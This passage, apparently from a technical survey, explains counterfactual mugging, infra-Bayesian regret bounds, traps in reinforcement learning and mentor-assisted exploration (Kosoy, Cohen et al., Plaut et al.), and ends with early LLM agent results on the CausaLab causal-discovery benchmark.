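Repeated play doesn't help in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin in each round. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns an average of 4,950 dollars a round (½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100), and a policy of refusing earns nothing.

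The agent only has a choice after tails. Paying then costs 100 and refusing costs nothing, so a value-based learner estimates their values as −100 and 0 and learns to refuse. It may notice that the heads rounds used to pay 10,000 and no longer do, but it has no action in those rounds to credit with the money. More experience only makes its estimates for tails more precise.

The learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies, by paying for a hundred rounds, refusing for another hundred and comparing the totals. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results showing that learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. They also cite recent work on predicting reward as a function of the policy, but leave open how practical learning over policies is. A policy specifies behaviour in every state, so there are far more policies than actions. With ten states and two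 actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies.

### Sets of probabilities in place of one

A predictor also makes it harder for the agent to have a true hypothesis, a condition called realizability. To describe the environment exactly, the agent would need to model a predictor that may itself contain a model of the agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that realizability is unrealistic for any agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent's computations.

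Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, any of which could be the true one, rather than the single distribution that an ordinary hypothesis gives. This set, called a credal set, is closed, and it is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and takes the action with the highest value.

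*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a 100-dollar bet on red less for the second urn than for the first, and the same is true of a bet on black. No single probability of red explains this, because it would make the two bets on the second urn worth 100 dollars in total, the same as for the first. If the probability of red can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case value of 30 dollars, compared with 50 dollars for the first.

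The same idea helps the agent that doesn't know about seasons. Acting yields a reward of 0.7 in summer and 0.3 in winter, and waiting always yields 0.5. The hypotheses that acting always yields 0.7 and that it always yields 0.3 are both false. The hypothesis that acting yields between 0.3 and 0.7, possibly varying each round, is true, although it leaves out the seasons. Under this hypothesis, acting guarantees only 0.3 and waiting guarantees 0.5, so the agent waits. It gets the 0.5 it expected, but it would average 0.6 if it knew the seasons and acted only in summer.

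### Regret against a guarantee

The usual definition of regret is too strict a standard for such environments. If an opponent foresees every choice between heads and tails and always counters it, the agent wins nothing, but the better fixed choice would have won at least half the rounds against the same moves. Any agent's regret against the best fixed choice therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) makes the same point about a similar problem and notes that sublinear regret becomes possible if the agent has a source of randomness independent of the problem. Appel and Kosoy cite a further obstacle: when actions have consequences over several steps, regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

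They measure regret against what a true hypothesis guarantees. If M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows for action a, regret after T rounds is

T × maxₐ min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[reward] − the agent's expected total reward,

taken in the worst environment M allows. The environment may pick a different distribution from M(a) in each round and may take the whole history into account.

To see how an agent can learn under this standard, suppose the agent that doesn't know about seasons has a second hypothesis, that acting has an expected reward of at least 0.6 in every round, whatever happened before. Over 1,000 rounds, it could act until its total reward falls 59 below 0.6 times the number of rounds so far, then wait from then on. If the second hypothesis is true, the chance of ever falling that far behind is at most exp(−2 × 59²/1,000), or about 0.1%, by a version of Hoeffding's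 inequality for rewards that may depend on the past. If only the first hypothesis is true, the agent stops before its total reward is more than 60 below what waiting would have given. This limit holds even if the environment gives high rewards for a while and then low ones, because the rule depends on the total.

The allowance of 59 comes from √(½ T ln T), which grows more slowly than T, so regret is sublinear. For a million rounds it would be about 2,630, or less than 0.003 a round. If both hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the more favourable one guarantees. Appel and Kosoy note that this holds for any algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its list, so the agent can benefit from a precise, more favourable hypothesis even when a vaguer one on the list is also true.

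### Bounds for imprecise bandits

Kosoy's thesis proves regret bounds for infinitely many actions and hypotheses. In one of its examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights on a small road network. Residents make a steady total number of leisure trips, but the split between beach and cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. The algorithm learns the total and looks for light settings that keep waiting times low under the worst split.

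The algorithm, called IUCB, extends UCB to credal sets. It keeps a list of hypotheses consistent with the data and picks the one that promises the highest guarantee. It then repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to narrow the list substantially. If the promise was false in a way that lowers the reward, the outcomes reveal it. The proof requires that:

- each hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome of an action, and does so through linear equations;
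- a finite number of unknown parameters identify the hypothesis and enter these equations linearly;
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too sharply with it;
- the true restrictions are among the hypotheses.

For D parameters, W equations and N rounds, expected regret is then at most of order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable norm. S is the sine of an angle, and it is small if the outcomes that satisfy the equations barely touch the range of possible outcomes. If S is close to zero, a tiny error in the equations can permit very different outcomes.

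Regret has a logarithmic bound if there is a positive gap g that satisfies the following condition. Whenever the reward guaranteed under a hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one, but the hypothesis's best action is in fact inferior, the average outcomes it allows for that action must differ from the truly possible ones by at least g. The environment then can't produce outcomes that fit the false hypothesis while giving the agent less reward than the agent could have guaranteed. Regret is at most of order R² × D⁴ × W^(5/3)/(S² × g) × ln N, again leaving out smaller factors.

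Kosoy also shows that some dependence on D, R and S is unavoidable. In one family of problems, as S approaches zero, regret grows at least as fast as N^((d−3)/(d−1)), where d is the number of action dimensions. For d = 21 that is N^0.9, which is barely sublinear. In the limit, the equations in this family become inequalities, so a large set of hypotheses of the form "at least this much" can be very hard to learn. The example with a threshold of 0.6 avoided this because it had only two hypotheses.

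Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to sequential tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. Their regret bound grows as √T over T restarts, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. For bandits with linear structure, they reduce the dependence on the number of parameters, D, from quadratic to linear.

These theorems replace realizability with a weaker assumption. The agent's hypotheses don't have to include an exact model of the world, but at least one must give, for each action, a set of distributions that contains the real one. If every set excludes the real distribution, the bounds don't apply. If a set is broad enough to be certain to contain it, the bounds may guarantee almost nothing.

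### Situations that never arise

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also assign a set of distributions to each policy. In counterfactual mugging, it would assign equal probability to −100 and 10,000 if the agent's policy is to pay, and certainty to 0 if its policy is to refuse. An agent deciding before the coin toss would therefore choose to pay. But if it applied Bayes' rule after seeing tails, it would discard the heads branch and refuse.

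The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the discarded branch. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moving that value into an offset, which the agent adds to what it can still earn. After tails, the policy of paying has an offset of ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 and a remaining value of ½ × (−100) = −50, for a total of 4,950. Refusing has a total of 0. The agent pays because paying has the higher total, as it did before the toss.

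This works only if the agent can learn from experience how outcomes depend on its policy. The pseudocausality condition rules out dependence on what the agent would do in situations it never meets. It requires that if a distribution of outcomes is possible under one policy, it is also possible under every other policy that behaves the same way in all the situations that arise under that distribution.

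Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates pseudocausality. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone after seeing both boxes full, so an agent that would take both always finds the large box empty. In that situation it acts exactly as a one-boxer would, so under pseudocausality a one-boxer might also find the large box empty. In the worst case both policies earn only the 100 dollars in the small box, and the infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

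Occasional errors by the predictor remove the problem. If it fills the large box by mistake in 1% of rounds, the two-boxer also sometimes sees the large box full and takes both boxes, so the two policies visibly differ. This allows a hypothesis in which one-boxers usually find the money and two-boxers usually don't.

The agent also handles a predictor that instead fills the large box if the agent would take only that box after finding it empty. Pseudocausality then adds the possibility that an agent that would fail this test finds the box full anyway. That outcome is better than finding it empty, so the worst case for failing the test stays the same and the agent still prefers to pass.

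Proponents claim that infra-Bayesian learners converge to the best policy's payoff in any repeated problem of this kind that satisfies pseudocausality. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition because the agent is asked for money in about half of all rounds, whatever its policy.

### A finite implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners. In each round it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite grid and follows the best one. As a check, they gave it only one distribution per hypothesis and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits. Its choices and regret matched those of a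 Bayesian agent exactly.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of worst-case choice, one arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, whose probability of paying off is never below 0.4. At worst it loses 0.3 a round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always plays the first arm can lose 0.5. The comparison is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because the Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also recommend the second arm.

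Their version of Newcomb's problem has 1 dollar in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one. One-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, and the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they tested. The result shows that choosing between whole policies avoids the value-based learner's mistake. It doesn't show that an agent can discover the predictor through experience, because this agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy.

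The most informative experiment uses a bandit with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-looking arm also sometimes loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the order of the arms, but considers the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents instead start with a 1% or 99% probability that the world is risky. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

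| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595. When the agent had the right prior in mostly risky worlds, Thompson sampling raised its median regret from 9.6 to 28.8, because the agent sometimes acted as if the world were safe.

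The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Its advantage was needing no prior for the risk, but a Bayesian's prior would have had to be badly wrong to cause harm. The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Under those assumptions, the better-looking arm earns 0.4 more than the other in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm looks better therefore avoids that arm whenever it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%.

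### The price of caution

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. It gave up 0.4 in nearly every round to avoid a danger that was present in one world in a hundred. The Bayesian agent would lose about 600 in the rare risky worlds, but its average regret would still be lower, at roughly 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 600 = 6.4, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Worst-case choice ignores the probability of danger even when that probability is known.

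The same caution limits what the agent can get from other players. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, an agent whose only hypothesis allows the opponent to do anything can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, although mutual cooperation would give it 3. Such an agent can defect forever and still have low regret by the infra-Bayesian standard.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to be pessimistic about everything. It assumes the worst case within a hypothesis, but it can learn which hypothesis is true, and IUCB is even optimistic between hypotheses. If the agent in the trap experiment had treated "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses and used IUCB, it would have tried the better-looking arm and learned from the results. In a safe world, this would have ended its loss of 0.4 a round. In a risky one, it would have led to a loss, perhaps of 1,000. The theory doesn't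 specify which uncertainties the agent should resolve by experiment and which it should only guard against, so the designer has to decide.

This choice explains why the theorems guarantee sublinear regret while Aryal and colleagues describe their agent's regret as linear. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, so an agent that always guards against a nonexistent danger loses the same amount every round. By Kosoy's standard, an agent that always chooses the second arm in the interval test has no regret, because the hypothesis guarantees only 0.4.

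Computation is another obstacle. Kosoy's analysis leaves out running time, and IUCB has to search all remaining hypotheses and all actions for the best guarantee each time it picks a new action to repeat. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret in their sequential setting. Aryal and colleagues keep their program fast by restricting it to small sets of hypotheses and problems with one state. The number of policies in a grid grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions and eleven possible probabilities for the first, one state requires 11 policies, and ten states require 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

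## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

In a bandit problem, a bad action lowers the agent's reward for one round, and the agent can choose differently in the next. A rover that tests how close it can drive to a cliff may not get another chance. A trap is a state or action after which the agent can no longer reach good long-run reward. Where there may be traps, exploring can lead the agent into one, and the usual guarantees fail.

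### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors it has never opened. One leads to a room where it gets a reward of 1 every round, the other to a room where it gets 0, and it can't leave either room. In world A the left door leads to the room with reward 1, and in world B the right door does. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, call this the Heaven or Hell problem.

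Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. Nothing it has seen distinguishes the two worlds, so p is the same in both. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p) × T in world A and p × T in world B. These add up to T, so for any p, its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin gives the best possible guarantee, an expected regret of 500 over 1,000 rounds.

Letting the agent wait outside for a reward of 0 doesn't help, because waiting reveals nothing about the rooms. If the agent eventually goes left with probability p and right with probability q, its regret is at least (1 − p) × T in world A and (1 − q) × T in world B. Since p + q is at most 1, the two regrets again sum to at least T. An agent that plans for the worst case has no reason to open either door, so it stays safe but has regret T in both worlds.

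### How the usual bounds exclude traps

Most published regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the agent is reset to its starting state at the end of each episode, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program that learns in a simulator. Plaut and colleagues object that resetting a robotic vehicle after a crash doesn't undo the harm.

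Some bounds instead define regret by comparing the agent at each step with the best it could do from its current state. Under this definition, a rover that drives off a cliff in the first round loses at most 1, because no policy could earn anything at the bottom. Compared with a rover that stayed on top and earned 1 a round, it loses about 1,000 in 1,000 rounds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that sufficiently general algorithms with sublinear regret measured from the current state eventually enter every trap they encounter.

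A smaller group of results assumes the agent has prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. Knowing a safe policy isn't enough by itself, as the example of waiting outside the doors shows.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

The earlier guarantee for Thompson sampling shows what the assumption of recovery adds. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) consider an agent with a countable list of environments that includes the true one. The agent draws an environment from the list, follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, which is long enough to contain nearly all the discounted reward, and then draws again.

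Let V*ₜ be the highest discounted reward attainable from round t on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Vₜ be the value of what the agent does. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected value of V*ₜ − Vₜ tends to zero in every environment on the list. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean, and the proof requires no assumption about traps. But V*ₜ is calculated from the agent's situation in round t. An agent behind the wrong door can only get 0, so V*ₜ and Vₜ are both 0 and the agent counts as optimal.

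To get sublinear regret as well, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability:

max over policies π of | E[V*ₜ after following the optimal policy] − E[V*ₜ after following π] | → 0 as t grows.

Even after following the worst policy for t − 1 rounds, an agent must be able to do nearly as well from then on as one that has behaved optimally. In the two-door example, the difference stays at 1 forever, so the condition fails.

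Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on how the agent discounts. Suppose it takes ten rounds without reward to undo a mistake. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, those rounds make up 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the agent's future value. This share doesn't shrink over time, so the environment isn't recoverable in this sense. If the agent instead weights round t by exp(−√t)/√t, its horizon lengthens over time, and the ten rounds make up about 5% of its future value at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round one million.

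Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 0.5 a round forever and a reward of 1 a round for ten rounds followed by nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option has a normalized value of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first. The agent therefore prefers the second option, and after the tenth round it receives 0.5 less per round than it would have under the first.

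The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues also warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might lead to high reward.

### Why an optimal agent must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this warning into a theorem. Their argument has three premises:

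1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment: with probability 1, the gap between V*ₜ and Vₜ tends to zero.
2. The true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the value of the agent's future never approaches the maximum of 1.
3. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain course of action would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability ε.

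Suppose a rover keeps coming back to a cliff and never drives off. Consider a second environment that is identical except that driving off the cliff leads to the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so premise 1 applies to it. Because the rover never drives off, its history and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second environment, driving off would be worth 1 every time the rover reaches the cliff, but by premise 2 the value of its actual behaviour stays below 1. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts premise 1.

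The same argument works if the rover has already driven off 50 times and survived, because paradise might begin on the 51st attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore repeats every computable course of action, of any fixed length, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually unless premise 3 stops being true.

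Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a mental hospital that takes away patients' pens. The word suits an agent that has lost most of its abilities, but their definition also covers a rover whose engineers have fenced off the cliff. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in the ordinary sense.

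Premise 1 is demanding, although weaker than sublinear regret, which compares the agent with what was possible from the start. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent with a bounded horizon can meet premise 1. That agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for agents whose gap vanishes only on average over time, which applies to situations that recur in a fixed share of rounds. They say that Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp try everything even if premise 2 is false.

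The theorem's weak point is the list of environments in which the agent must do well. The rover has to drive off the cliff only because that list includes a world with paradise at the bottom. The dogmatic prior had the opposite effect, keeping an agent from exploring by making it expect hell if it did. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that could rule out such a paradise in advance, but the agent would need prior knowledge that it can't safely get from experience.

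### Giving up optimality

Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should give up asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he realised he might be missing out on something enormous.

Like the seller who returned to the familiar price, a Bayesian agent such as AIXI may stop testing an option once it expects to lose more than it gains from further tests, and so never find out that the option was better. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what full exploration leads to.

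They also suggest letting someone else explore. They compare this to how parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, but sometimes lets a mentor act. The more it expects to learn by watching, the more likely it is to hand over control.

Mentee has two guarantees. The probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero, because its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn. The value of its policy also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, because it eventually predicts accurately both the reward it would get by copying the mentor and the reward it gets from its own choices. The proof assumes a bounded horizon and that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's policy and the true environment.

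Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps.

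Mentee is safe only in how it explores, though. When it acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and destroy itself. Its value guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current state.

### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's agent also has to avoid traps when it acts on its own. In each round it either acts or delegates to an adviser. When it delegates, it then observes the adviser's action and the result. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with a policy for the adviser.

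The adviser must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run;
- it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

An adviser who picks at random among ten safe actions satisfies both for any ε below 0.1. Such an adviser would have linear regret if it acted alone, so delegating forever isn't a solution.

The agent draws a hypothesis as in Thompson sampling and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action in the current state under every hypothesis the agent still considers. If so, the action is safe whichever of these hypotheses is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because a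 very unlikely hypothesis could otherwise keep it delegating. This introduces a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

In the two-door example, the agent might draw world A and want to go left. It delegates because the adviser would never go left in world B. The adviser goes left, which rules out world B and puts the agent in the good room. This single delegation reduces the agent's regret to zero, whereas without help it couldn't guarantee a regret below T/2.

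Kosoy's general bound depends on the discount factor δ through H = 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. For N hypotheses and A actions, the total regret is at most of order

N^(3/2) × ((1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4) × H^(3/4),

leaving out a factor that depends on the logarithm of N. The quantity t measures how costly mistakes outside traps can be. The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), with high probability. From the factors in H alone, an agent with H = 100 million would lose about 1% of the possible reward and delegate about 100 times.

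The factor N^(3/2) makes the bound much weaker in practice. With 100 hypotheses, this factor equals 1,000, so even without the other factors, H must exceed 10¹² before the bound guarantees anything. The parameters also have to be set for a particular discount factor. Plaut and colleagues criticise this because it means the result doesn't imply that the agent's average regret per round falls over time.

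The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) describes two extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper it announces. In one, under further assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its rewards or its adviser's advice. In the other, the agent can prevent some catastrophes that the adviser couldn't prevent alone.

### When rare questions are not enough

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of complete hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses an assumption about similar situations. In each round the agent sees a state and can either act or ask what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of these probabilities over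 all rounds.

The assumption, called local generalisation, limits the harm from applying advice to a slightly different state. Suppose the mentor's action in state s′ is used in state s. The probability of avoiding catastrophe may then differ from that of the mentor's own action in s by at most

L × (distance between s and s′),

for some constant L.

Access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, its regret can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, even when the mentor always avoids catastrophe.

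A made-up case shows why. States lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent meets them at random. The line is divided into 10,000 equal segments, and a coin toss for each segment decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe equal to the distance from the state to the nearest segment where that action is safe, so L = 1. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 segments. In the other segments it chooses wrongly half the time, so it makes at least 450,000 mistakes on average. Each mistake carries an average risk of at least 1 in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is above 11, and the chance of avoiding all of them is below 1 in 50,000.

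Wider segments would let the agent learn all of them, and narrower ones would make each mistake less dangerous. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, some width in between will always make the agent fail in a long enough run.

### Mentors with simple policies

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that isn't too complex. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure complexity by either VC dimension or Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. If it is finite, the agent can succeed as long as the states are spread out enough that no small region comes up too often. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, and if it is finite, the agent can succeed even when an adversary chooses the states.

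The main algorithm asks for help in two circumstances:

1. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer. It uses these weights to draw the policy it follows.
2. Before taking the action that policy recommends, it looks for an earlier state, close to the present one, in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, it asks.

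For states described by n numbers, the number of questions over T rounds grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and constants. The added risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's actions in the same states, shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), even though the number of dangerous decisions keeps growing.

Under the first formula, the share of rounds with questions falls to a tenth after a million rounds when n = 1, but only after 10⁴² rounds when n = 10. For inputs like camera images, the theorem shows that asking less often is possible in principle but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

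For states on a line, one algorithm has a bound with explicit constants. If the line has length 1 and the mentor switches between actions at most K times along it, one setting of the algorithm asks at most 5 × T^(3/4) questions over T rounds and adds at most 2LK/√T to the risk. For a million rounds with L = 1 and a single switch, that is about 158,000 questions and an added risk of 0.2%. In the case with random segments, K is about 5,000, and the bound on the added risk is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

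### From safety to reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, like an autonomous car that never moves. Plaut and colleagues prove that algorithms with the safety guarantee above also earn nearly as much as the mentor in any Markov decision process with finitely many actions, including those with traps. They define regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and letting each act separately, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor avoids, the agent's loss counts in every later round.

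The proof splits regret into what the agent loses by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and what it loses by ending up in worse states. The algorithm never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. Its safety bound, R, therefore holds for every function that varies little enough between nearby states.

Plaut and colleagues first put the reward in place of the probability of avoiding catastrophe. This shows that worse actions cost at most R in total. They then use the probability that the next state falls in a given set. This shows that in each round the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in any set of states, with a difference of at most R. Worse states therefore cost at most R per round. Altogether,

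regret ≤ (T + 1) × R.

Since R tends to zero, regret is sublinear. In the example with a single switch, regret is at most about 2,000 over a million rounds. For the main algorithm, it grows as T^(2n/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The agent doesn't need to see any rewards, because it learns only from the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first sublinear regret guarantee for general Markov decision processes. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may stay mediocre. They also list practical limitations: the agent must see the full state, know the class of policies and measure distances between states perfectly. The last requirement amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

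| Work | What the mentor must be like | What carries over between situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trusted to explore safely, with a policy among the agent's hypotheses | Whatever the agent's hypotheses about the environment imply |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and has some chance of acting optimally in every state | Whatever follows from a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true |
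| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Follows a policy from a known, simple class | The mentor's action is nearly as safe in a nearby state |
| Plaut and colleagues | The same | The mentor's action also leads to similar next states and rewards |

### Copying an action without knowing why it is safe

At the two doors, the agent doesn't know which action causes which result. The mentor does, so the mentor's choice gives the agent evidence about the results. As the example of the prize and the frog showed, an agent must not treat its own choice as evidence of this kind. Kosoy's agent avoids this mistake because it draws conclusions from the choice of an action only when the adviser made it.

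The mentor doesn't need to understand the causes either. Cohen and colleagues consider letting a mentor veto dangerous actions instead of taking over. They prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger, but think it often can't in complex environments. A mentor may never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet see nothing wrong when an agent proposes it. An agent that explores only through the mentor's actions still benefits from the mentor's habits.

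Copying becomes dangerous when the mentor acts on information that the agent lacks. Suppose a nurse gives a drug to patients with certain symptoms unless they are allergic to it, and the agent can see the symptoms but not the allergy. The agent sees the nurse sometimes give the drug to patients with these symptoms, so by Kosoy's rule the drug is safe for all of them. If 2% of such patients are allergic and the drug would kill them, an agent that gives it to the next 100 has an 87% chance of killing at least one. Kosoy excludes this case by assuming that the agent sees the full state, as do Plaut and colleagues.

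Local generalisation also makes an assumption about causes. Two mushrooms may look the same except for the colour of their gills, and one may be deadly. If the agent's description puts them at a distance of 0.01, L has to be at least 100, and the bounds on risk and regret grow in proportion to L. A description that gave gill colour more weight would solve this, but choosing it requires knowing that gill colour matters. Plaut and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when the description covers only physical position, but argue that it should hold for sufficiently rich descriptions.

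The agent may also fail to notice when the reason for the mentor's choice no longer applies. An agent that has watched a sailor set sail whenever the barometer is high can copy him safely without understanding air pressure. If someone jams the barometer at "high", the reading still looks familiar, so the agent doesn't ask the mentor and sails into a storm on one day in five. It would ask only if its description of the state included evidence that the barometer is broken.

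Finally, an agent can copy a mentor's mistakes. If the mentor belongs to the community with the morning ritual, an agent that performs the ritual forever has no regret relative to that mentor, although it loses 1 a day. Kosoy's second condition rules out such an adviser because they never take the optimal action, which is to skip the ritual. But an agent that doesn't know what makes the sun rise can't tell whether its adviser meets this condition.

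## What the guarantees cover in deployed agents

The agents in the theorems follow a fixed procedure, such as UCB or a search for the parents of the reward. An agent built on a language model chooses its next step by generating text, and no proof describes how it will explore. Researchers can still measure how well it explores by building an artificial world whose causal graph they know, letting the agent experiment there, and comparing its conclusions with the truth. Four benchmarks from 2026 take this approach.

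### Experiments in artificial worlds

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations linking three to seven variables determine the properties of crystals, including their resonance frequency. The agent sees a few earlier measurements, changes the properties of one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. It also writes down its current causal graph at every step, so *CausaLab* can score the prediction and the graph separately. The graph's score is F1, which combines the share of claimed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph.

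A model could predict accurately and still produce a poor graph. With six variables and no experiments of its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could combine measurements with its own experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% but its F1 rose to 0.80. Giving the smaller GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of someone else's experiments raised its accuracy from 48% to 90% with four variables, but made its graphs worse.

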